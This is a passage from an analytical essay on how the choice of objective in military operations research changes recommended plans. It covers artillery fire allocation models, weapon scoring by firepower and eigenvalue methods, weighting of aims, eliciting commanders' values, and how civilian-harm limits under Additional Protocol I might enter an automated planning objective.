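Concentrated fire scores better on the sum of force ratios, and the even split scores better on the other three measures. A program that maximised the sum would choose a plan that scores 14 per cent below the even split on the survivor difference. A program that maximised the survivor difference would choose a plan whose sum is 13 per cent below that of concentrated fire. A referee suggested that Taylor and Brown examine how the best plan under one criterion scores under another. They agreed that this would be interesting but examined only the form of the plans.

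The best plan reverses because area fire has diminishing returns when the score counts men and increasing returns when the score is the force ratio. Half the guns, firing at one position for the whole hour, kill 23.6 of its 60 defenders. The other half would kill only 14.3 more there, because fewer defenders are left to hit, but would kill 23.6 at the untouched position. The force ratio has the number of defenders in its denominator, so the second half of the guns adds more than the first. The first half raises the ratio at a position from 1.17 to 2.10, a gain of 0.93, and the second half raises it from 2.10 to 3.67, a gain of 1.57. Under that score, an even split is the worst fixed division of the fire.

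Which plan is better depends on what happens after contact. If the attackers need odds of three to one to take a position, concentrated fire takes one position and the even split takes neither. If they need only two to one, the even split takes both positions and concentrated fire still takes one. Concentration scores better on the sum of force ratios in both cases, so that measure suits a commander who needs one gap in the line and can exploit it, but could mislead one who needs both positions.

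Taylor and Brown conclude that the choice between splitting and concentrating fire depends only on whether the score measures local or overall advantage. That is true of the four formulas they compared, but other scores built from local force ratios can favour splitting. Multiplying the two ratios instead of adding them gives 4.28 for concentrated fire and 4.41 for the even split. Scoring each plan by its lower ratio gives 1.17 and 2.10 respectively. Adding the ratios allows a very high ratio in one sector to make up for a poor one in the other, and this affects the result as much as the division into sectors does.

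### Which position to fire at first

The two kinds of score can also send the guns to different places. Under the sum of force ratios, firing at a position for the whole approach raises the score, compared with leaving that position alone, by

α[r(e^(cT) − 1) − (a/c)(e^(cT) − 1 − cT)]

where r is the force ratio there at the start and T is the length of the approach. The best plan fires at whichever position has the larger gain. If the coefficients are the same in both sectors, that is the position where the attackers already have the better odds.

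The attrition scores lead to a different rule in the simplest case, where a defender's worth is proportional to the rate at which he destroys the attackers' worth (w₁ = ka₁v₁ and w₂ = ka₂v₂, with the same k). The best plan then depends on the products a₁c₁v₁y₁ and a₂c₂v₂y₂, which are larger where the defenders are more numerous, more exposed to artillery and more dangerous to the infantry. All the fire goes to the position with the larger product until the two products are equal. Position 1 then receives the share c₂/(c₁ + c₂) of the fire, so both positions shrink at the same percentage rate and the products stay equal.

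Suppose that position 1 in the numerical case has only 40 defenders and position 2 still has 60. The sum of force ratios is highest, at 7.10, when the guns fire at position 1 for the whole hour. The survivor difference is highest, at 101.9, when the guns fire at position 2 for about 24 minutes, until it too has 40 defenders, and then split their fire evenly between the two positions. Firing only at position 1 gives a survivor difference of 82.6. The guns therefore start by firing at different positions under the two plans, although the commanders have the same forces and information.

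The sum of force ratios is also harder to maximise by trial and error. If all the guns start on position 2, the score is 5.67. Moving a tenth of the fire to position 1 lowers it to 5.53, so a program that made small changes and kept only those that raised the score would stay there and never find the plan that scores 7.10. Taylor and Brown met the same difficulty in their proof, where several kinds of plan, including some that split the fire, passed the standard tests for an optimum under this score. They had to compare the totals to find the best one.

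### When the attrition scores agree

When defenders are valued in proportion to the damage they do, the survivor difference, the survivor ratio and the loss ratio lead to exactly the same plan. Pugh and Mayberry claim that the loss ratio and the loss difference are almost equivalent, so in this case they are fully equivalent. With other weights, the three measures lead to plans of the same general form but with different timing.

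The timing differs because killing a defender both reduces the number of enemy survivors, which is worth w, and stops him from shooting more attackers, which is worth more the earlier he dies. Near the end of the approach, he has almost no time left to shoot, so only w matters. If w is high at position 1 relative to the damage its defenders do, the best plan ends with all the guns firing at position 1, whatever they were doing before.

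Taylor and Brown calculated the greatest length of this final phase for a 30-minute approach. Each attacker was worth 15 points, a defender at position 1 was worth 4, and a defender at position 2 was worth 1.5. Defenders at position 1 were therefore worth more than two and a half times as much as those at position 2, whereas weights proportional to the damage would have made them worth only a third more. The final phase lasted up to 7.93 minutes under the survivor difference. Under the survivor ratio it lasted up to 11.37 minutes, in a battle that ended with 200 attackers in each sector and 50 defenders at position 2. With these weights and coefficients, it could never exceed 11.55 minutes, however well the attackers did.

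A little algebra explains the gap. Let A be the total worth of the surviving attackers, B that of the surviving defenders, and J the ratio A/B under the best plan. A small change to the plan raises the ratio only if the change in A is greater than J times the change in B. The survivor ratio therefore leads to the same plan as the survivor difference with every defender's worth multiplied by J. When the weights are proportional to the damage, multiplying them all by the same number doesn't change the plan. Otherwise, a high J makes the defenders' final value count for more relative to the attackers they might still shoot, which lengthens the last phase. The same argument applies to the loss ratio, with the ratio of losses in place of J.

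The scores also require different information. Under the survivor difference, a commander needs to know the enemy's strength at the two positions and the effectiveness of the weapons to time the final phase. Under the survivor ratio, he also needs to know his own infantry's strength. Under the loss ratio, the timing also depends on how strong both sides were at the start, and Taylor and Brown found the calculation so difficult that they gave no numerical example.

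### Kawara's switching time

*An Allocation Problem of Support Fire in Combat as a Differential Game* (Kawara, 1973) models an infantry advance as a differential game, in which both players make choices continuously while equations describe how the situation changes. Each side has infantry and artillery, and its artillery can fire at the enemy's infantry or artillery. The payoff is the ratio of the two sides' infantry at the end.

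Kawara found that artillery should fire first at the enemy's artillery and later at its infantry, and that the time of the switch does not depend on either side's strength. This holds only if neither side's artillery can be wiped out before a certain time. The result would be convenient because a commander could set the switch time in advance without knowing how many troops he faced.

*Determining the Class of Payoffs That Yield Force-Level-Independent Optimal Fire-Support Strategies* (Taylor, 1977) examined which payoffs make the optimal fire-support strategy independent of force levels. Taylor derived an equation that any such payoff must satisfy and showed that Kawara had chosen essentially the only suitable type. He also found that measures of infantry superiority that look equivalent can lead to strategies of different forms.

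A simplified version in which only one side chooses its targets shows how this can happen. Suppose the enemy's guns always fire at the friendly infantry, and each destroys a fixed percentage of it per hour. The friendly guns can either destroy a fixed percentage of the enemy infantry per hour or knock out enemy guns at a constant rate. If the payoff is the ratio of infantry strengths, only percentage changes matter. Firing at infantry gives the same percentage gain at any time, while knocking out a gun saves a larger percentage of the friendly infantry the more time remains before contact. The two options are equally good at a fixed time before contact, say two hours, whatever the numbers on each side.

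When the payoff is the difference in infantry strengths, the same percentages must be converted into men. If the friendly infantry will end the battle twice as strong as the enemy's, one per cent of it is twice as many men as one per cent of the enemy's, so protecting it remains the better choice for longer, and the switch comes one hour before contact. If it will end half as strong, the switch comes four hours before contact. The equations are unchanged, but the best time to switch now depends on enemy strength.

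Changing the equations can remove it too. In *Differential-game examination of optimal time-sequential fire-support strategies*, Taylor (1978) studied a similar contest in which the two sides inflict losses differently. The best strategies there depend on the strength of the forces, and the attacker sometimes has to divide his artillery between the enemy's infantry and guns.

### How far the results carry over to real combat

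The preference for splitting fire in the numerical case comes partly from how the artillery kills. Suppose observers direct it onto individual targets, so that it kills 40 defenders in the hour wherever it fires. With 60 defenders at each position again, both plans leave 150 attackers and 80 defenders, a survivor difference of 70. The sum of force ratios still favours concentration, by 5.17 to 3.75, but the attrition scores no longer favour splitting. Taylor and Powers (1977), in *Comparison of a Deterministic and a Stochastic Formulation for the Optimal Control*, report that in Taylor's earlier work the best distribution of fire likewise depended on the law of attrition, and also on whether the battle ended at a set time or when one side reached a breaking point.

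Lanchester equations usually treat casualties as a smooth flow, although real casualties occur one at a time and by chance. Taylor and Powers compared the two treatments for a force that divides its fire between two types of enemy, using the difference in the worth of survivors as the payoff in both. Computer memory limited most of their random battles to five combatants of each type. When the smooth version ran for its full length, the best plans in the two versions had the same basic form, though the switch between targets could come at a different time. The plans differed more when the smooth version predicted a narrow victory. In the random version of one such battle, the force had a fair chance of running out of time or losing, and its best plan gave up trying to win in favor of a more dependable score.

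Taylor and Brown's model leaves out other things that an artillery commander would care about. Shelling makes defenders take cover even when it misses, which is a reason to put some fire on both positions. Concentrating fire on one position also reveals where the main attack will come. The model assumes that the attacker knows the enemy's strength and every coefficient exactly, and that his infantry do no damage while they advance. Taylor and Brown needed this last assumption because the best plan under the sum of force ratios otherwise has no simple form.

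The defenders in this model also make no decisions. Taylor and Brown used optimal control, which treats only one side as a rational decision-maker, as Geddes (1986) points out in *An Algorithm for Allocating Artillery Support in the AirLand Research Model*. A defender who saw the guns concentrating on position 1 might move men out of it, and the calculated gain there would shrink.

In *Application of Differential Games to Problems of Military Conflict* (Taylor, 1970), Taylor called such models too simple to take literally and proposed using them to generate hypotheses for computer simulations and field experiments. *Some Differential Games of Tactical Interest* (Weiss, 1959) had set up an early game of this kind. Taylor and Brown cite Weiss for the view that a simple model is useful when it exposes relationships that a detailed one would hide.

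The fire-support example is enough to show that planners who agree about the facts of a battle can still choose different plans if they use different measures. It does not establish whether an artillery officer should concentrate fire or split it. To find out whether the choice of measure has a large effect in a realistic battle, an analyst can run a more detailed simulation once for each measure and compare the plans.

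In the 1980s, Geddes wrote his algorithm for a simulation of war in central Europe that would at first have no human players, so software had to assign the artillery its missions. His rules aimed to reduce the enemy's power by a specified amount within a limited time while using as little friendly power as possible. This is an attrition objective, and it might produce the wrong fire plan for a simulated commander who needed a breakthrough at one point. It also requires a single unit of "power" for measuring infantry, artillery and everything else on the battlefield.

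## Weighing unlike forces and aims on one scale

Measuring everything in one unit of power, as Geddes's rules did, requires deciding how many infantrymen are worth one gun. Comparing aims poses the same problem when one plan saves tanks but takes longer and another gains ground but uses up aircraft. Analysts have mostly dealt with this by giving each weapon a score and each aim a weight.

### Firepower scores

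The simplest method is to give each type of weapon a score, multiply it by the number of those weapons in a unit, and add up the results. *Models, Data, and War* (Stockfisch, 1975), a RAND Corporation critique written for the US Air Force, reproduces such scores from a 1973 Army manual for umpires of field exercises.

| Weapon | Score |
|---|---|
| Rifle, at 300 metres | 1 |
| Rifle, at 500 metres | 0.5 |
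| Machine gun | 6 |
| Tank with a 105 mm gun | 32 |
| 155 mm howitzer | 50 |
| TOW antitank missile | 60 |
| 8-inch howitzer | 100 |

By these scores, a US mechanized infantry battalion was worth 3,346 points at 300 metres and an opposing medium tank battalion was worth 1,200. The umpire then adjusted the ratio for whether the defender was in the open or dug in, and whether the attack came from the front or the flank.

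This may be good enough for an exercise that has to keep moving. But analysts also used such totals, which they called firepower indexes, to compare the strength of whole armies. Stockfisch judged the conceptual basis of these indexes "unsound or questionable" because nobody knew how to weight infantry, armour, artillery and aircraft against one another. The ballistics figures behind the scores also had major uncertainties, and there was almost no hard data from field trials. He thought better data would not solve the weighting problem, and regretted that the indexes had hidden how much of the answer was guesswork.

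A weapon's fixed score is also the same against every target. Ten TOW launchers add 600 points, as much as 600 rifles do, even if the enemy has no tanks.

### Valuing a weapon by what it destroys

One way to account for the target is to value a weapon by the worth of what it destroys. A missile that destroys tanks is then worth more than one that destroys trucks. This definition is circular, because a tank's worth depends on what it destroys in turn, which may include the missile launcher. It can still be possible to solve for both values together, as with two unknowns in a pair of simultaneous equations.

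Holter's *A Method for Determining Individual and Combined Weapons Effectiveness Measures* sets out a version for a study of American and Soviet forces in Western Europe. Its premise is that the value of a group of weapons is proportional to the enemy value it destroys per unit of time. The worked example has two weapon types on each side, and the table gives the number of enemy weapons that one weapon of each type kills per hour.

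| Firer | Enemy type 1 | Enemy type 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Blue type 1 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Blue type 2 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Red type 1 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Red type 2 | 0.10 | 0.05 |

A Blue weapon of either type kills 0.15 Red weapons an hour, so a simple count of kills would rate the two types equally. The calculation of their values starts by giving every Blue weapon a value of 1. A Red type 1 weapon then destroys 0.10 units of value an hour, and a Red type 2 weapon destroys 0.15. If these figures are used as the Red values, a Blue type 1 weapon destroys 0.10 × 0.10 + 0.05 × 0.15 = 0.0175 units an hour, and a Blue type 2 weapon destroys 0.0200. Blue type 2 is therefore worth 1.143 times as much as Blue type 1. Repeating the calculation with this ratio as the starting value of Blue type 2 gives 1.135, and further rounds hardly change it. Blue type 2 is worth more because it is better at killing Red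 type 2, the more dangerous of the two Red weapons.

In matrix form, let B and R be the tables of Blue and Red kill rates, and let v_B and v_R be the lists of weapon values. The premise gives

βv_B = Bv_R

βv_R = Rv_B

where β is the value that one unit of value destroys per hour. Substituting the second equation into the first gives

β²v_B = BRv_B

Multiplying v_B by the matrix BR scales every entry by the same factor, β², so v_B is an eigenvector of BR and β² is its eigenvalue. β² is about 0.0185, so β is about 0.136 per hour. With Blue type 1 set at 1, the values are 1.14 for Blue type 2, 0.78 for Red type 1 and 1.15 for Red type 2. Analysts call this the eigenvalue method, or the antipotential-potential method.

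Holter gives each side 100 weapons of type 1 and 25 of type 2. Blue's force is then worth 128.4 Blue type 1 weapons, and Red's is worth 107.3. If the kill rates stay constant, so that losses follow the square law, the two totals shrink exactly as two forces of identical weapons would. Holter calculates that after about two hours Red will have lost 30 per cent of its value and Blue 19.6 per cent. Stiller (1995), in *An Analysis of Three Methods for Computing Weapon Scores and Importances*, showed that only the eigenvalue weights give totals that follow the square law. For battles that the square law describes, this gives the eigenvalue method a justification that a table of expert scores lacks.

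Comparing Blue weapons with Red ones takes a further assumption, because the premise fixes only the relative values of weapons on the same side. Holter linked the sides by using the same β in both equations. Other conventions can mislead. Suppose an analyst scales Red's values so that one weapon of each Red type has the same combined value as one of each Blue type, and Red has 112 weapons of one type and 28 of the other instead of 100 and 25. Red's total is then 132.4, more than Blue's 128.4, although Blue would win under the square law. With Holter's scaling, Red's total is 120.1, below Blue's. Holter found that two of the three earlier conventions he examined did not indicate which side was stronger.

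### Where the scores go wrong

Stiller, a mathematician working for the US Army's Concepts Analysis Agency, pointed out that eigenvalue scores measure how much a weapon can destroy and leave out how vulnerable it is. In Holter's example, if the rate at which Red type 1 kills Blue type 1 rises from 0.05 to 0.06 an hour, the value of Blue type 2 falls from 1.135 to 1.104 times that of Blue type 1. Blue type 1 gains relative value even though it has become easier to kill, because Red type 1 is now more dangerous and Blue type 1 is the better weapon against it. Stiller's own example, with three weapon types on each side, shows the same effect. A program that used such scores to decide which weapons to expose would also need a measure of how long they would last.

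Stiller also reports complaints that the scores can be too sensitive to small changes in the kill rates and can be zero for a major weapon. He traces both problems to battles that split, or nearly split, into separate fights. For example, two identical forces of tanks and aircraft might fight a battle in which a tank kills 0.10 enemy tanks an hour, an aircraft kills 0.12 enemy aircraft an hour, and each kills only 0.001 of the other type an hour. An aircraft is then worth about 20 tanks. If the rate at which tanks kill tanks rises from 0.10 to 0.14, a tank is worth about 20 aircraft, so the relative value changes by a factor of about 400. If tanks and aircraft never fired at each other, the solution with the largest eigenvalue would give one of them a value of zero.

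The scores are much steadier when every type of weapon fights every other. Stiller varied one kill rate at random 1,500 times in his three-type battle, with a standard deviation of 5 per cent, and the standard deviation of every score was below 2 per cent. The method therefore works least well where an analyst most needs an exchange rate, such as between an air battle and a ground battle that have little effect on each other.

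The Concepts Analysis Agency used a different formula in ATCAL, a procedure for carrying results from detailed combat simulations into larger and coarser ones. According to Robinson's report to the US Army, *Competitive Tradeoff Modeling* (2002), the formula seems to have begun as a way to approximate the eigenvalue weights with less instability, and to have no theoretical justification of its own. Stiller compared the two methods on data he had built to give nearly the same kill rates. Blue type 3 was worth 0.48 of a Blue type 1 by the eigenvalue method and 1.80 by ATCAL. A program using the eigenvalue score would give up two type 3 weapons to save one type 1, while a program using the ATCAL score would give up a type 1 to save a single type 3.

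Changing the scoring method also affects any result calculated from the scores. *Consistent Scoring of Weapons and Aggregation of Forces* (Taylor, 1997) examined TACWAR, a theatre-level war model that the US Joint Staff used. TACWAR calculated a force ratio from eigenvalue scores, then looked up the casualties for that ratio on a curve drawn from historical battles. But the people who drew the curve had scored the forces in those battles by another method. If a past battle counts as three to one under the old scores and two to one under the new, the model will take casualties from the wrong point on the curve. Taylor wanted analysts to rescore the historical battles and redraw the curve before using it.

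He preferred the approach of Trevor Dupuy, a retired US colonel, who applied one set of scores to past battles and to predictions. Dupuy admitted that his scores were arbitrary, but thought that using them consistently would make up for much of this. He also did not simply add up the scores for antitank weapons, air defence and air support. In his formulas, extra antitank weapons count for less when the enemy has few tanks, and air power cannot fully replace ground power. This deals with the problem of the ten TOW launchers, but it makes a weapon's score depend on everything else in the battle.

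Stockfisch warned against treating the output of one untested model as data for another, and none of these methods removes that objection. Holter's study took its kill rates from six days of fighting in a computer simulation. The rates also depend on which units happened to meet. A tank that spent the simulation facing infantry will have a low kill rate against tanks, however effective its gun is against them.

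### Weights on aims

Even a perfect score for forces leaves out time, ground and whatever else a commander wants from the battle. The standard method is to score a plan on each aim, multiply each score by a weight, and add the products. Papayiannis (2022), in *A Robust Decision Making Framework for Optimal Strategy Selection in Warfare*, uses it to decide what share of a force a commander should commit. The enemy commits everything, chance affects the losses on both sides, and the payoff combines three aims:

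Φ = θ₁E[φ(B − R)] + θ₂E[φ(B − B_min)] + θ₃e^(ζT)(1 − π)B₀

B and R are the friendly and enemy strengths at time T, when conditions are likely to change, and E is the expected value. The first term rewards an advantage over the enemy, the second rewards staying above a minimum strength B_min, and the third rewards keeping forces in reserve. In the third term, B₀ is the starting strength, π is the share committed, and ζ sets how much the reserve will matter later. The function φ squares a difference and keeps its sign. The weights θ₁, θ₂ and θ₃ add up to 1.

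The framework is robust to mistaken beliefs about the battle. The commander collects probability estimates from several experts, weights them by how far she trusts each one, and chooses the plan that does best under the least favourable estimate within a set distance of the experts' estimates. The framework does not protect against mistaken weights, which she fixes beforehand. Papayiannis acknowledges that the decision relies strongly on them.

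The first two terms square a strength and the third does not, so the unit of strength can change which strategy ranks higher. Suppose that the weights are equal, ζ is zero, and Blue starts with 120 tanks and wants to keep at least 60. If Blue commits everything, it ends with 80 tanks to Red's 40. If it holds 60 tanks back, it ends with 78 to Red's 44. Counted in tanks, full commitment scores (40² + 20² + 0)/3 = 667 and holding back (34² + 18² + 60)/3 = 513. Counting in companies of ten tanks reverses the ranking, with full commitment scoring 6.67 and holding back 6.93.

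Squaring has other effects that a commander might not expect. It favours gambling when Blue is ahead, because an even chance of leading the enemy by 80 tanks or by none scores twice as much as a certain lead of 40. It also lets a large lead make up for falling below the minimum strength.

### Why a weight needs a range

Analysts usually avoid the problem of units by scoring the plans on each aim from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. In the example below, a brigade has 100 tanks and three possible plans. These scores are in brackets.

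| Plan | Tanks left | Ground gained | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontal attack | 60 (0) | 20 km (1) | 12 hours (1) |
| Flank march | 90 (0.75) | 14 km (0.70) | 30 hours (0.25) |
| Bombardment | 100 (1) | 0 km (0) | 36 hours (0) |

With weights of 0.40 for tanks, 0.30 for ground and 0.30 for time, the frontal attack scores 0.600, the flank march 0.585 and the bombardment 0.400. If the commander moves 0.05 of the weight from time to tanks, the flank march leads the frontal attack by 0.610 to 0.550. Moving only 0.01 makes them equal, and few people could say with confidence whether their weight for tanks is 0.40 or 0.42.

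Suppose she keeps the second set of weights, but the staff drop the bombardment because the ammunition has not arrived. Nobody was going to choose it, but it was the worst plan for ground and time and the best for tanks, so dropping it changes the other plans' scores. With two plans left, the frontal attack scores 0 for tanks and 1 for the other two aims, and the flank march scores the reverse. The frontal attack now wins by 0.55 to 0.45.

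The reversal happened because removing the bombardment from the list narrowed the ranges that the weights covered. With the bombardment included, the weight of 0.45 for tanks covered a range of 40 tanks, and the weight of 0.30 for ground covered 20 kilometres, so a kilometre was worth 1.3 tanks. Without it, the same weights covered 30 tanks and 6 kilometres, so a kilometre was worth 3.3 tanks, although the commander had not changed her mind about the value of either. Saying that tanks are "more important" than ground has no definite meaning until she specifies how many tanks and how much ground.

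The remedy is to fix the ends of each scale before anyone proposes a plan, so that adding or dropping plans doesn't change the scales. The decision-maker then compares how much she values moving from one end of each scale to the other. For example, she might say whether she would rather go from 60 surviving tanks to 100 or from no ground gained to 20 kilometres, and how strongly she prefers it.

Measuring the distance to a goal also requires weighing unlike attributes on one scale. *Theory of Effectiveness Measurement* (Bullock, 2006), a US Air Force dissertation, defines effectiveness as the distance between the present situation and a desired end-state, so that commanders can track their progress over time. In an example about a security force responding to a terrorist attack on an air base, Bullock puts the different attributes on a common scale and weights them before calculating the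 distance.

### Choosing without fixed weights

If nobody trusts the weights, the staff can first reject any plan that another plan matches or beats on every aim. Suppose they add two plans to the original three. A river crossing would leave 85 tanks, gain 12 kilometres and take 32 hours. The flank march is better on all three counts, so no sensible weights could favour the crossing. A staged attack would leave 70 tanks, gain 15 kilometres and take 24 hours. No other plan matches or beats it on every aim, so it joins the frontal attack, the flank march and the bombardment in the undominated set.

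Removing dominated plans needs no weights, but it rarely leaves only one. If 100 plans had random and unrelated scores, about five would be undominated on two aims and about 14 on three. A commander can look through 14 plans, but a machine that has to act within seconds still needs a rule for picking one.

The undominated set also contains plans that a weighted sum will never rank first. The staged attack scores 0.25 for tanks, 0.75 for ground and 0.50 for time. Averaging the scores of the frontal attack and the flank march, with the frontal attack counted twice, gives 0.25, 0.90 and 0.75, so whatever the weights are, at least one of the frontal attack and the flank march will score at least as well as the staged attack. Yet the staged attack is the only choice for a commander who needs at least 65 tanks afterwards and has to finish within 24 hours.

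Another approach is to try a range of weights and see where the best plan changes. Suppose ground and time equally share the weight not given to tanks. The frontal attack is then best when the weight for tanks is below 0.41, the flank march between 0.41 and 0.66, and the bombardment above that. A commander who is sure only that her weight for tanks lies between 0.45 and 0.60 can order the flank march without being more exact. If her range runs from 0.35 to 0.50, she still has to decide whether the weight is above or below 0.41. The number of combinations grows fast as aims are added, and someone still has to say which weights are reasonable.

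A third approach keeps one aim as the payoff and turns the others into requirements. Suppose the commander ignores time and wants to take as much ground as possible while keeping at least a minimum number of tanks. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume she can divide the brigade between plans, and that the result is the average of the plans' results, weighted by the share of the brigade assigned to each.

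| Tanks that must survive | Most ground she can gain | Cost of requiring one more tank |
|---|---|---|
| 70 | 18 km | 0.2 km |
| 80 | 16 km | 0.2 km |
| 95 | 7 km | 1.4 km |

The last column is the shadow price of the requirement, meaning the kilometres she gives up for each additional tank saved. Up to 90 tanks, she can save more by moving part of the brigade from the frontal attack to the flank march, giving up 6 kilometres to save 30 tanks. Beyond 90, she has to replace the flank march with bombardment, giving up 14 kilometres to save 10 tanks. If she would give up half a kilometre per tank but not a whole kilometre, she should set the minimum at 90. She can decide this from the shadow prices without stating a general weight for tanks.

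Robinson's *Shadow Prices for Measures of Effectiveness, II* applies this idea to a contest between two sides. In its general model, each side designs a force to maximise some measure of merit while meeting requirements on other measures. The two sides can have different requirements, and whether one side meets its own may depend on what the other does. A solution is an equilibrium, in which neither side can do better by changing its force alone. It yields a shadow price for every requirement on each side, which shows a planner how much a stricter requirement would reduce that side's measure of merit once the enemy has responded.

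*Shadow Prices for Measures of Effectiveness, I* uses a simpler linear model to derive shadow prices for requirements to kill enemy weapons. In a special case, these prices are the eigenvalue weights. In rough outline, Blue wants the cheapest force that will destroy a set number of each type of Red weapon per hour. The price of each Blue weapon in that force equals the total value of its kills, with each kill valued at the shadow price of the requirement it helps to meet. Red solves the same problem in reverse. If the shadow price of killing a weapon is proportional to what its owner would pay for it, the prices satisfy Holter's equations. Eigenvalue scores are therefore the right weights when a side needs kills, but a different requirement, such as holding a river line, would produce different prices.

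A requirement of 90 tanks treats 89 as failure, and requirements may conflict. None of the five plans both leaves at least 80 tanks and finishes within 20 hours, so a program with both requirements could not recommend any plan until someone relaxed one of them. An equilibrium model also needs the enemy's measure of merit and requirements, and such games can have several equilibria with different trade-off rates.

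### Who supplies the weights

DeWees and colleagues want commanders to supply these values in advance and in writing, mainly so that anyone who later questions a decision knows who was responsible for it. A commander might have to record, for example, that she recognises a 12 per cent chance that a pilot will not survive a mission and judges the target to be worth that risk. They warn that the arrangement will collapse if commanders are unwilling to make such statements or cannot see the trade-offs the machines make. They also want commanders to be able to adjust the values themselves, through controls simple enough that they will not go back to slides and radios.

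Otherwise, someone else usually supplies the weights without saying so. Stockfisch proposed that anyone shown a number should ask whether it came from a measurement or a model and, if it rests on personal judgment, whose judgment and which institution that person belonged to. An officer using the manual would have had trouble answering these questions about the tank's score of 32.

A commander's stated values may be inconsistent. Suppose she says that a kilometre is worth two tanks, that an hour's delay is as bad as losing one tank, and that a kilometre is worth four hours. The first two answers imply that a kilometre is worth two hours, not four. A program that uses only two of the three answers will run without revealing the inconsistency, and its plans will depend on which two the programmer entered. Staff can detect the inconsistency by asking the commander more questions than the formula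 needs.

Answers also depend on the wording of the question, which, as DeWees and colleagues mention, changes people's willingness to take risks. In the best-known experiment, Tversky and Kahneman asked students to choose between two programmes for fighting a disease that would kill 600 people. One would certainly save 200, and the other had a one-in-three chance of saving everyone. Seventy-two per cent chose the first programme, but only 22 per cent chose it when told that 400 would die under it. A commander might likewise accept an 88 per cent chance that the pilot survives but balk at a 12 per cent chance that she dies.

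The form of the answer also affects the trade-off people express. Tversky, Sattath and Slovic offered people two road safety programmes, one of which saved more lives at a much higher cost. About two-thirds chose the one that saved more lives. Other participants saw the same programmes with one figure missing and filled in the figure that would make the two equally good. Only about 4 per cent of their answers implied a preference for the programme that saved more lives. Choosing an option and filling in a missing figure are both standard ways of finding a trade-off between lives and money, yet they gave nearly opposite results. Von Nitzsch and Weber found that people also fail to adjust their weights enough when the range of a scale changes, the mistake that reversed the brigade's choice of plan.

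These experiments did not involve commanders choosing between military plans, and training may help. DeWees and colleagues recommend teaching officers decision science, which the US Air Force has begun to do for some of its generals. An analyst can also ask a commander about the trade-off in several ways and test the range of weights her answers give. If the flank march is best across that whole range, her inconsistency does not affect the choice of plan.

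Commanders sometimes disagree even about whether an outcome is a gain or a loss. Bullock quotes a Second World War exchange in which General Orlando Ward told George Patton that his division had been fortunate to lose no officers that day. Patton replied that this was bad for the enlisted men's morale, and told him to put officers out in front as observers until a couple were killed. Whether a scoring system counted the lack of officer losses as a success would therefore depend on whether it used Ward's values or Patton's.

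Values that were accurate when a commander set them can also go out of date within days. In the two-day war, an aircraft lost more than a third of its value overnight, and a kilometre of ground may matter little once the enemy has left the river. A commander at headquarters can revise her weights each evening, but an automated system that acts in seconds will use the last ones she entered, perhaps before she knows the situation has changed.

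## Civilian harm and legal limits in the objective

A commander may decide how many tanks a kilometre of ground is worth, but the law of war limits the civilian harm she may accept in return for a military gain. The main limit is in the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC)'s *Protocol Additional to the Geneva Conventions of 12 August 1949*, a 1977 treaty that lawyers usually call Additional Protocol I.

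Article 51(5)(b) of the treaty prohibits an attack if the expected civilian deaths, injuries and damage would be "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". This rule of proportionality covers incidental harm, such as the deaths of people who live beside an ammunition depot. Article 51(2) prohibits deliberate attacks on civilians, however great the advantage. The ICRC's online casebook lists the tests in order: the weapon and tactics must be lawful, then the target must be, and only then does the question of excessive harm arise.

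### Why the rule is not yet a formula

A programmer might try to write the rule as

forbid the attack if h > kM

where h is the expected civilian harm, M is the military advantage, and k is the amount of harm per unit of advantage at which harm becomes excessive. The treaty supplies no value for k and no unit for M. Even h needs weights, because it combines deaths, injuries and ruined buildings.

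Chatham House (2018), a London research institute, gives a similar account of the legal reasoning, in which the attacker assigns a value or weight to the expected harm and balances it against the value of the advantage. The institute calls "excessive" a wide but not indeterminate standard and recommends that armed forces develop methods to help planners assign the weights.

*ARMOR 2025* (2026), a benchmark of how well language models know military law and doctrine, includes a question about a unit that has found a target whose destruction would bring a "significant" advantage and probably cause 15 civilian casualties. The correct answer is that the unit may attack only if the harm is not excessive and it takes feasible precautions. The rule doesn't specify how much harm is excessive, so a model can choose that answer without deciding whether 15 casualties would be.

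The military advantage also depends on the situation. Destroying a bridge may be worth a great deal the day before an enemy division needs to cross it and almost nothing the day after. Many Western states have declared that they count the advantage of an attack as a whole, not of its separate parts, so the value of one strike can depend on what the planner counts as part of the same attack. Whether an attack is lawful also depends on what the planner could have known at the time. In a paper on cyber operations, the ICRC describes the standard as that of a "reasonable commander", a trained and experienced person who uses the available information in good faith. The death toll alone therefore does not prove whether an attack was lawful.

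De Wijze, Statman and colleagues (2020), in *Unreliable Protection*, tested whether people who know the rule apply it the same way. According to the Israel Democracy Institute, where one of them worked, the study covered 289 academic experts in law and moral philosophy from 11 countries and 234 military officers. *Unreliable Protection* reports that experts and officers, unlike laypeople, responded well to the factors that ought to matter. But the experts disagreed on how many civilian deaths were acceptable, so their judgments do not settle the size of k, even though the principle that more advantage can justify more harm settles its sign.

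### A price, a ceiling and a prohibition

An objective can account for civilian harm in three simple ways. A program can subtract a penalty λ for each expected civilian death and maximise M − λh, where h is the expected number of deaths. It can maximise M among the plans that keep h at or below a ceiling H. Or it can rule out every plan that attacks a protected person or object and maximise M among the rest.

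Suppose an enemy garrison supplies its front line from a depot in a town. A daylight raid would destroy the depot. A night raid with smaller bombs would destroy part of it while the streets are empty. A third plan would wreck the waterworks to force the garrison to leave for lack of drinking water. Article 54 forbids attacks on drinking water installations for that purpose. Its exception for supplies that only the armed forces use does not apply here, because the townspeople drink the same water.

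| Plan | Advantage | Expected civilian deaths | Score at 2 points per death |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daylight raid on the depot | 100 | 40 | 20 |
| Attack on the waterworks | 85 | 25 | 35 |
| Night raid on the depot | 60 | 4 | 52 |

With a penalty of 2 points per death, the program chooses the night raid. With a limit of 30 deaths, it chooses the waterworks, which offers the greater advantage of the two plans within that limit. With only the prohibition, it chooses the daylight raid, because the objective does not count the 40 people who would die near a lawful target.

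The penalty per death gives the most humane result here, but only at this level of stated advantage. If headquarters decides that the garrison matters three times as much, the daylight raid scores 300 − 80 = 220, the waterworks 205 and the night raid 172. With the same penalty per death, the program now selects a plan with 40 deaths instead of one with 4. No finite penalty sets an upper limit on harm. At 2 points per death, a plan that would kill 1,000 civilians scores above zero if someone values its advantage at more than 2,000 points.

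### What can be said for a price

Of the three, only a penalty of λ per expected death compares harm with advantage, as the treaty does. If a program allows an attack only when M − λh is positive, it allows at most 1/λ deaths per point of advantage, which is the same as setting k to 1/λ. The penalty also raises a plan's score for each expected death it avoids, whether the expected toll is 3 or 300. Anyone reviewing the system can read λ and dispute it.

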